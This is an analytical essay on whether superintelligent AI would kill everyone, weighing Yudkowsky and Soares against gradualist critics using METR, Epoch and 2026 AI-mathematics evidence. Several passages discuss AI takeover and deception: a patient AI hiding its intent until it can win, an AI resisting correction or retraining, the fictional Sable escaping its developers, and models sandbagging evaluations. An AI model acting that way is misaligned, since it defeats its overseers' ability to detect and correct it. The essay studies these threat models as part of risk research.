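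Chess is closer to the AI case, because the loser is trying hard to change the outcome. But forecasting the winner relies on a long record of games between players of known strength, and it assumes a fair start. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that DeepMind's program AlphaZero was superhuman only from an equal position. It estimates AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points, so a grandmaster could win if AlphaZero started with a big enough handicap. In a conflict with AI, people would start out in control of the chips, the factories and the power supply, and nobody knows how large a handicap that would be for the AI. A chess program is also designed to win, whereas people disagree about whether an AI would want to defeat humanity at all.

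There is no record of past contests with a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's evidence about where AI ends up comes from his theory of how capable minds work and how hard it is to give them the right goals. He doesn't need to know the path if that theory is right. But if it is wrong, he gains little by imagining many paths that all end badly, because he used the same theory to imagine each of them.

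### One magnet or three

Suppose an iron weight swings from a string over a table, with a magnet directly beneath the point where the string is attached. Friction gradually slows the weight until it stops above the magnet. Releasing it from a different place or pushing it partway through changes its route and how long it takes, but not where it stops.

If the single magnet is replaced with three strong ones at the corners of a triangle, the weight will stop near one of them, and a tiny difference in where you release it can decide which. If the arrangement is symmetrical, the weight should stop at each magnet about a third of the time over many random releases. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that we can often predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system this way, even when we can't predict what it will do on a particular occasion.

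With three magnets, a gentle push can change where the weight stops until the weight has too little energy to escape the nearest magnet. After that, a gentle push only makes it wobble there, and you can predict where it will stop as reliably as with one magnet.

Yudkowsky's most confident claim is about an AI that has already passed the point where its outcome can be changed. A gradualist can accept that claim and still think that people have time to steer AI towards a different outcome before that point. There may also be more than two possible outcomes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the common view that humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything or succeeds and then solves all its other problems.

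### What people could do on the way

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that the book sometimes assumes society will reach superintelligence without responding to the danger. Job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism could first alarm the public enough to bring about regulation, and researchers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. In the book's story, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, by the end of its training. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects that an AI started the later plague. Kraus found these assumptions unrealistic in 2025 and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable.

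Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they aren't forecasting the details of the story. But if every path they consider includes a passive public, the paths lead to the same end partly because of that assumption. *AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason to expect time for a response. AI affects the world only once people turn new methods into applications and adopt them widely, and each stage has speed limits.

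The strength of the objection depends on which forecast it targets. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, stresses that the book's title makes a conditional claim, that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with modern methods. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this an easy prediction, but they don't think it is easy to predict whether humanity will build superintelligence soon. If governments banned superintelligence, or researchers found a fundamentally better way to align it, the condition would not be met and the claim could still be true. But if Kraus's suggestion of improving safety one generation at a time worked with methods like today's, the claim would be false.

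Yudkowsky has also forecast that people will in fact die. This stronger forecast does depend on what people do along the way. According to Kraus, he wrote in 2022 that survival was "unattainable", and he told the columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Harms was answering, gives a 90 percent chance that people build AI that could decide to seize power, and a 30 percent chance that ordinary training then fails to align it. He gives another 30 percent chance that better methods also fail, 40 percent that people don't catch the AI and shut it down after near-misses, and 80 percent that it could then defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives a 2.6 percent chance that all five happen. If we grant Yudkowsky his pessimism about alignment and raise both 30 percent figures to 100, the total is 29 percent. If we also assume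 that people never shut the AI down, it rises to 72 percent. So even people who agree with Yudkowsky about alignment can get very different totals, depending on how they expect people to respond to a near-miss.

Harms objects that a list of stages can leave out other paths to the same outcome, such as someone deliberately using an obedient AI to kill people. The objection is fair because any one path is less likely than the outcome itself. But some interventions block many paths at once. A worldwide halt, which MIRI itself wants, would prevent both the accident and the deliberate attack.

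### Whether the pressure outlasts the response

The main reply to Kraus is that interventions only delay the outcome, because the pressures towards it remain. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that if developers saw an alarming sign and backed off to fix the problem, they would fail, and somebody else would go ahead anyway.

For this reply to work, Yudkowsky has to show that lasting safety is very unlikely compared with disaster, not just that the danger persists. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a 10 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence that kills everyone and a 5 percent chance that people reach lasting safety, through a ban that holds or an alignment method that works. The chance that disaster comes first is then 10/(10 + 5), or two-thirds. If lasting safety is as likely each year as disaster, the odds are even. If it has no chance, disaster is certain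 in the end, and halving the yearly danger only delays it.

Yearly estimates of AI risk are easy to make up. Harms notes that if you guess a 99 percent chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, you get a 63 percent chance that it kills everyone in that time, even though you knew almost nothing about most of those years.

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares cite the response to COVID as evidence. The world didn't ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or infectious, even though a laboratory leak may have killed millions. They think a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI might even help companies argue for building a stronger one to defend against the next disaster. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they add that warning signs are no use to people who don't know what to do about them.

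They also describe how NASA recovered from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA worked out the probable causes and changed the spacecraft, and six of its seven later attempts to land people on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to how well the engineers already understood the spacecraft, and they think AI developers are nowhere near that level of understanding. But they don't think it's easy to predict whether there will be major warnings about AI. They accept that politicians who had prepared in advance could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, much as some US officials used the September 11 attacks as a reason to invade Iraq.

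One poor response to a pandemic can't show how often warnings fail. Researchers would learn more from a set of past shocks chosen without knowing how governments had responded. They would need to find out how long any new restrictions lasted and whether rivals took over the forbidden work. For AI, they would also need to estimate how much alignment research could achieve during a delay, because a ban that eventually collapses may still give that research enough time.

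### Timing, order and outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes them as saying they don't know whether humanity has ten years left. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's criticism of the biological-anchors forecast, which tried to estimate a date.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Give no date | Gives probabilities, which he has revised a lot |
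| Order of events | Say little, though Yudkowsky doesn't expect world output to double over four years before the end | His main claim is that AI transforms the economy and research before it can overpower humanity |
| Final outcome | Their main claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Leaves it open, but takes the risk of catastrophe seriously |

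Christiano's claim about the order of events commits him to several predictions. In 2021 he expected AI in any given field to become gradually more useful until its output matched that of people, and then to take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. He also expected coding assistants to go from bad to slightly less bad, and to speed up programming very significantly before the end. When Yudkowsky asked what would follow if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025, Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, but not if things merely felt crazy.

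Christiano complained that he couldn't hold Yudkowsky to comparable predictions. Yudkowsky's view seemed to him to predict "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", so he couldn't tell what it ruled out. He thought Yudkowsky ought to expect AI to jump quickly to superhuman ability in many fields, and some applications to go from worthless to enormously valuable. Otherwise, everything Christiano predicted could happen and Yudkowsky could still say that AI's abilities would one day explode.

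If the sharp-threshold and gradualist views make the events before the end about equally likely, those events can't show which view is right while there is still time to act, even if the endpoint forecast is correct. Yudkowsky also can't use AlphaGo and GPT-3 as evidence for a forecast that covers only what happens after the turbulence. But he cited them against the gradual picture, so he must also hold some view about the turbulence itself, and later events can count against that view.

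Yudkowsky did call one outcome "pretty darn prohibited" under his model, namely the trillions of dollars in AI investment and revenue that Christiano expected, though he hoped to find something earlier to bet on. He in turn complained that too many different events could seem to fulfil Christiano's predictions. For example, a narrow AI might help design a chip that lets people write a research paper in one month instead of two. Yudkowsky asked whether this would count as AI doubling the speed of research, which Christiano expected to happen before any explosion. Christiano answered that the output of the whole field would have to double, after allowing for any bottlenecks that remained in practice. This prediction could be proved false if somebody can measure the field's output.

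## What smooth benchmark trends show

Nobody can measure the output of a whole research field directly, so people mostly judge how fast AI is improving by successive models' scores on fixed tests. They plot each record score against the model's release date and fit a trend line by least squares. They often put the scores on a logarithmic scale first, because steady percentage growth then appears as a straight line.

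Such a line can be smooth even if the abilities behind it are not. Suppose a benchmark has a thousand tasks, and AI goes overnight from never solving a task to always solving it. If these jumps are spread over several years, the average score still rises gradually. A gradualist can reply that the economy also averages over many tasks, so it should change gradually too. But if only one of the thousand tasks matters for safety, a sudden jump on that task would barely move the average.

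### A hundred steps in a row

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the metric. A small gain in reliability per step makes a big difference on a long task. If a task has 100 independent steps and an AI must get every one right, it finishes about 5 percent of the time at 97 percent reliability per step, 37 percent of the time at 99 percent, and 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent.

Here is an invented case in which the error rate per step halves every year.

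| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Success on a 100-step task | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2 | 2 | 13% | 34 steps |
| 3 | 1 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 4 | 0.5 | 61% | 138 steps |
| 5 | 0.25 | 78% | 277 steps |

Errors per step halve at regular intervals and the length of task a model can complete doubles at regular intervals, but success on the 100-step task stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. A buyer who needs 100-step tasks will experience something like a jump, though someone tracking errors per step could have predicted when it would happen.

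In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed many tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller language models scored at about chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric had produced many of the jumps. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases came from two all-or-nothing metrics. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the scores rose smoothly with model size.

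Metrics don't explain every threshold, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even on measures that give partial credit.

The 2023 result supports the gradualist idea that a smooth quantity often underlies a jump. This helps with safety only if people identify the quantity beforehand and know what level of it leads to success. Partial credit can also be the wrong measure, since a payment to an account number with one wrong digit isn't nearly right. Someone on Yudkowsky's side can argue that real-world effects depend on finished tasks, but that doesn't make the jump unpredictable, and the jump in the table takes several years.

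### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known trend line in AI, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tracks something like the last column. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks take people longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which this curve crosses 50 percent. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

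In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a larger set of tasks introduced in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. A shorter doubling time gives people much less warning. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, requires between seven and eight doublings. That takes more than four years at seven months each, and about two years and eight months at 131 days.

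The measurements are rough. METR (2026) noted that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, but the upper end of the range was 2.3 times that. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress, so a jump of that size could go unnoticed. A jump equal to two years of progress would be too large to miss, because even at the older, slower rate it would have multiplied the horizon more than tenfold.

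The hundred-step picture is also too simple for these results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. If its errors were random, it should have had mixed results on nearly every task of around that length, because six runs at even odds all succeed only once in 64 times. It seems instead to have lacked abilities that particular tasks required. The horizon can still grow smoothly if models acquire such abilities at different times.

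In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure, and METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and that the doubling time on the original plot was about four months. But models did worse at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said he wasn't surprised.

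Gradualists can fairly say that the trend has stayed smooth since 2019, through several changes in how developers train models. This is good evidence against large jumps in ability at well-specified software tasks. It is weaker evidence against the view that the decisive change will come late, or will involve the kind of judgement that METR has only just begun to test. People who hold that view should still say how much longer the trend would have to stay smooth to count as evidence against it.

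### A bend in the trend

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether progress had sped up. It compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date, on each of four measures. The measures were METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, an index based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the following six months.

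Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines fit the measures best overall, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as older models.

The straight line on each side of the break fits the gradualist view that developers found a better method and then made steady gains with it. *METR Time Horizons* expects those gains to slow. It argues that developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and that they can't keep expanding it as quickly once this training takes a large share of their computing budget.

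A sharp-threshold researcher can point out that anyone who extended the pre-2024 line would soon have been wrong. Yudkowsky objected to extending Moore's law in the same way, although here the trend changed without anything like superintelligence. The data are also consistent with more dramatic growth than two straight lines. On any single measure, several curves that keep getting steeper fit about as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate.

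WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under those limits. Epoch also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

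### One company speeds up, another reports that it hasn't

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's Claude models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident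 that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

On these figures, the trend got steeper without a large break. After a year at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models are 0.9 years ahead of where the old trend would have put them. AI Impacts, which also measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, called a jump large only if it reached 100 years. However, a field moving this fast could change the world without ever getting a century ahead of its trend, so the time people have to react is a better guide to danger than the size of the jump.

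The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the points on the same graph also fit a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and a slope 1.63 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that data from the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

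The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), questions whether AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of progress in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. The industry's frontier did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration. But it attributes the present pace mainly to AI, based on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't settle the question.

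On the gradualist side, Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher if the rate of progress has doubled. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the original growth and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Under the simple assumption that these matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which implies a four- to nine-fold speed-up in labour. She raises this to about tenfold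 because several months of faster progress have used up easy ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

Her estimate depends heavily on METR's attribution to AI. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, most of the tenfold figure disappears. If her estimate is right and the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation she calls naive reaches superintelligence within a year, with no break in the curve.

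Mowshowitz, who thinks progress this fast would probably kill everyone, said that neither the doubling nor the lack of visible bottlenecks surprised him. He was surprised that METR's staff hadn't expected this. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. So the report changed the gradualist's mind more than Mowshowitz's, as one would expect if Mowshowitz had already thought METR's findings were likely.

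According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. That fits what Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected, that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became good at it. They disagreed about how long that stage would last, which can't be determined from a growth rate measured over one year. Christiano also predicted that the output of the whole field would double, but one company's benchmark scores can't show that it has.

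Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. If the information would do that, Anthropic knows something useful that its rivals don't, even in one of the most crowded fields in the world. This lends some support to Yudkowsky's point about unshared knowledge. But companies often keep ordinary improvements confidential, and knowing something useful is much less than having a secret that lets one company leap ahead.

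In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

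DeepMind's report gives gradualists an example of AI doing much of the work without causing an intelligence explosion. It also shows that having AI write the code isn't enough to speed up the research. But DeepMind and Anthropic used different indexes, and no outsider compared the two companies by the same method, so both reports could be true.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons extrapolated from METR's are 41 times as long as the tasks AI handles inside Google and 33 times as long as those it handles inside OpenAI. If the horizon for real work doubled every four months, as the benchmark horizon does, it would grow 41-fold in less than two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the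 extrapolations implied.

### The mathematics of 2026

Progress in mathematics looks far more like a jump. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

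AI Impacts' method gives a rough estimate of the jump's size. People had resolved at most 31 of these problems in 34 years, so at that average rate another 32 would have taken at least 35 years. Resolving them took half a year, so the jump equals more than 34 years of progress at the old rate. It would pass AI Impacts' 100-year mark if people had previously resolved ten or fewer.

This is a jump in the number of famous problems solved, but the AI's ability may still have improved gradually. A problem stays open only if the best mathematicians have failed to solve it. An AI somewhat below their level will therefore solve hardly any, even if it is improving steadily, and once it passes them it will suddenly be able to solve many. Both views of AI progress predict an abrupt rise in the count, so the rise does little to show which view is right.

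The count also depends on how many problems a lab tries. In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many others it had tried and failed to solve. A comment at Understanding AI guessed that at most 1 to 5 percent of attempts had succeeded. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed to its model, or 9 percent. Even at the 5 percent guessed for August, 4,000 attempts would have produced 200 results, so a large part of the rise from ten to 372 may come from trying more problems. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the problems differed, and OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent on another set.

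Counting only full solutions also hides partial progress. OpenAI's model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27 percent. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by AI models' ratings of their importance, lists 243 of its 500 as open with some cases solved. A count can also rise because people pay more attention to the problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them because people found or verified years-old solutions.

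The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came after a partial result. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on the centre line of a strip. Until October, mathematicians had excluded them only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's release then excluded them from an eighth of the width on each side. A gradualist can cite this as the slightly worse result they expect before the full one. But the problem had been open since 1859, and the partial result came only about six weeks before the proof, which is the kind of short warning Yudkowsky expects.

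Earlier tests indicated the direction of these advances better than their date. AI had won olympiad gold medals in 2025, and progress on Epoch's mathematics index had sped up by April 2026. Those tests use questions with known answers, so a high score doesn't show when AI will start solving open problems. Epoch AI also keeps a set of unsolved problems whose proposed solutions can be checked by a computer program. By early August, AI had solved 3 of the 50, mostly among the less interesting ones. That was a warning two months before the October release. Even so, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz couldn't tell in August how far the new model was ahead of earlier ones.

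Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the October result on the Riemann hypothesis was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that two very different solutions used a trick from his own papers. Sauer's example fits Yudkowsky's claim that familiar ideas can suddenly achieve much more when someone combines them the right way. The mathematicians' surprise is weaker evidence, since people who don't follow AI closely can be surprised by smooth progress.

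The effect on the world has been smaller. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects the ideas to find uses in time. Mathematicians also weren't trying to keep the problems unsolved, whereas people would try to stop an AI that turned on them. Still, whether an AI could defeat human opposition also depends on how its abilities compare with those of humans. If steady improvement can take AI from proving almost no famous theorems one year to proving dozens the next, it could produce a similar jump in AI's ability to win a contest for control.

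### Scores and the ability to resist correction

None of these trends measures a system's ability to resist correction. They also depend on models performing as well as they can. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model cheated to get a high score, but a model that deliberately did badly would just score below the trend line.

METR assesses danger separately from capability. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its estimate of the acceleration, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But the review considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

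A gradualist thinks we should hope for warnings that come while the risk is still low. A sharp-threshold researcher can reply that a low risk in July is weak evidence about later models, and that nobody knows how much further progress would make them dangerous. The warning was also slow to reach the public, since METR published its judgement almost four months after the date of the models it concerned. At 1.9 times its old rate of progress, Anthropic would have advanced as far in that time as it previously did in about seven months.

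## Whether the one-try argument needs a jump in capability

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mainly about whether AI capability would jump. By the time the 2025 book came out, AI had been improving along fairly smooth trend lines for years, and people argued more about whether smooth progress would make anyone safer. Max Harms of MIRI says one of the most useful things he learned from the book is that its main argument doesn't depend on AI rapidly improving itself. Several reviewers thought it still depended on some kind of jump.

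### A change of situation

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the greatest difficulty in aligning superintelligence is a gap between "before" and "after". The passage, which Barnett and colleagues quote, contains three premises:

1. Before some point, an AI can't kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone.
2. People can test alignment methods only before that point, because nobody would survive a failed test to learn from it afterwards.
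3. The methods have to work after that point, the first time.

People will therefore have to rely on methods they have never tested in the conditions that matter most. None of the premises is about how long AI takes to cross the gap. Bensinger illustrates this with a general who receives one new soldier a day. If a coup takes 10,000 soldiers, he needs more than 27 years to collect them, and his army never grows suddenly. His superiors can watch him throughout, but until the end he would lose if he rebelled, so a patient traitor would behave the same way as a loyal general.

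The argument requires a change of situation but not a jump in capability. Its premises don't imply that everyone dies, because a general who was loyal with 9,999 soldiers may well be loyal with 10,000. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that methods that work before the gap will probably fail after it. They have separate reasons for this, and a jump would strengthen those reasons, because test results are a weaker guide to an AI that has changed a lot since it was tested.

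Yudkowsky gave his fullest defence of the argument in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had slowly leaked past a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months in space. Although the probe travelled to Mars continuously, NASA had only one try with it. Yudkowsky says his argument does not assume that AI takes over instantly or that people can learn nothing from weaker AI.

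The example shows that gradual change and a single try are compatible, but not how often single tries fail. Another probe Yudkowsky discusses, Viking 1, worked on Mars for six years, although nobody could reach it to make repairs. Its engineers could correct mistakes by sending software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and never regained contact. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that a mechanism for correcting errors can itself break. A gradualist can point out that the mission had already succeeded by then.

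### What Collier thought was missing

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk. In *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), she argues that if AI progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one try at alignment. She thinks the one-try claim assumes that today's AIs are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. Yudkowsky had told her that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff. She disagrees, and finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain without "some radical discontinuity".

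Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, where "IABIED" abbreviates the book's title. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. What engineers already know about spacecraft will help, but if they miss, everyone dies. Harms agreed that a long period of work with weaker AIs would be valuable, but he thought a failure with a weaker AI would be practice at a related and probably easier task, not another try at the real one.

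He is right that continuous progress doesn't by itself provide a second try. But practice may determine whether the only try succeeds, so Collier's main concern still stands. In a comment under his reply, she withdrew her strongest wording, which said that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion. She still thought the book's case required "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She thinks gradual progress gives people a good chance of a good outcome but doesn't guarantee one, whereas the book argues that everyone will die. She would have agreed with a book that called the risk unacceptably high.

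Put this way, her objection is to the book's certainty. If the last AI that people can safely test is almost the same as the first one that could defeat them, it is hard to be sure that a method that worked on one will fail on the other.

Collier also doubts that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on the opposition. An AI could surpass human experts in many fields and still lose. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in MIRI's stories would need many slow, real-world experiments. She thinks a lot will depend on how people, and people working with other AIs, respond while AI is that capable but can still be beaten. Better defences could therefore delay the point at which an AI could win, but they would have to keep improving as fast as AI does to stop it from ever reaching that point.

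Some of the disagreement comes from the book's story about Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world. Sable thinks for sixteen hours, using a new way to run many lines of thought in parallel, and works out how to escape its developers' control. Collier reads this as a jump. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares kept Sable from improving itself very much until it had already won, to show that their argument didn't need an intelligence explosion. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that a real company would probably increase the parallel thinking in smaller steps, if only for practical engineering reasons. He thought things would probably still go badly if the company was as careless as he expects. The story contains a fairly large step, but the one-try argument doesn't need it.

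### Microsoft and the dragons

Barnett and colleagues point to the large range between an AI that is powerless and one that can take over the world. Microsoft falls within this range, since nobody could easily switch it off, but it couldn't easily conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend time in this range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people notice problems and correct them. They compare this with genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. After many generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but earlier generations would have given people plenty of opportunities to make the process safer.

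The Microsoft example shows that the book's "before" and "after" leave out an AI that could stop people from changing its goals but would lose if it tried to kill everyone. People would survive its failures and could learn from them. But they might not be able to retrain it, so this middle range is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Microsoft also depends on human employees and has to obey human courts, and an AI might not have either constraint.

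In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the suggestion that AI might improve slowly by imagining people who try to enslave unfriendly dragons. They argue that it makes little difference how quickly the dragons grow up, because the adults will agree among themselves to roast their keepers. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them easier to tame, and that it would at least give the keepers more time to learn about them. They add that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

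The dragon story assumes that the dragons are unfriendly, that they cooperate, and that their keepers learn nothing useful while the dragons grow. If all three assumptions hold, how fast the dragons grow hardly matters, but a gradualist rejects at least the third. The history of language models supports the gradualist view that people learn from weaker systems, but it can't show whether the lessons will be enough, because OpenAI learned all of them from models that could not have defeated humanity.

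### An AI that might win

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, doubts that there will be a distinct before and after. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he points out that AI's abilities pass human level at different times, and that people will use AI to defend themselves as it improves. If alignment fails, he expects accidents of growing size long before one that kills everyone, which would mean that humanity had many tries and failed at all of them. Yudkowsky replied that the gap is between failures people can learn from and failures that kill the observer, and that moving through it continuously "does not change the need to generalize across them".

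Readers then looked for something that could change continuously between those two conditions. The number of tries can't, since, as one commenter noted, it is hard to imagine an AI that kills everyone only if people fail to align it three times in a row. The AI's chance of winning is a better candidate. Another commenter supposed that this chance rises by one percentage point a day and that the AI attempts a takeover once it reaches 23 percent, so nothing happens for 22 days. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. But if the AI waits until it believes it has a 99 percent chance, it still has a 94 percent chance when the same trick makes it act.

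The amount of warning therefore depends on how patient the AI is. Learning from failed takeovers is also dangerous unless AIs attempt them when they are almost certain to lose. With invented figures, if AIs make five independent attempts and each has a 10 percent chance of success, people have only a 59 percent chance of surviving all five. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, people have a 95 percent chance.

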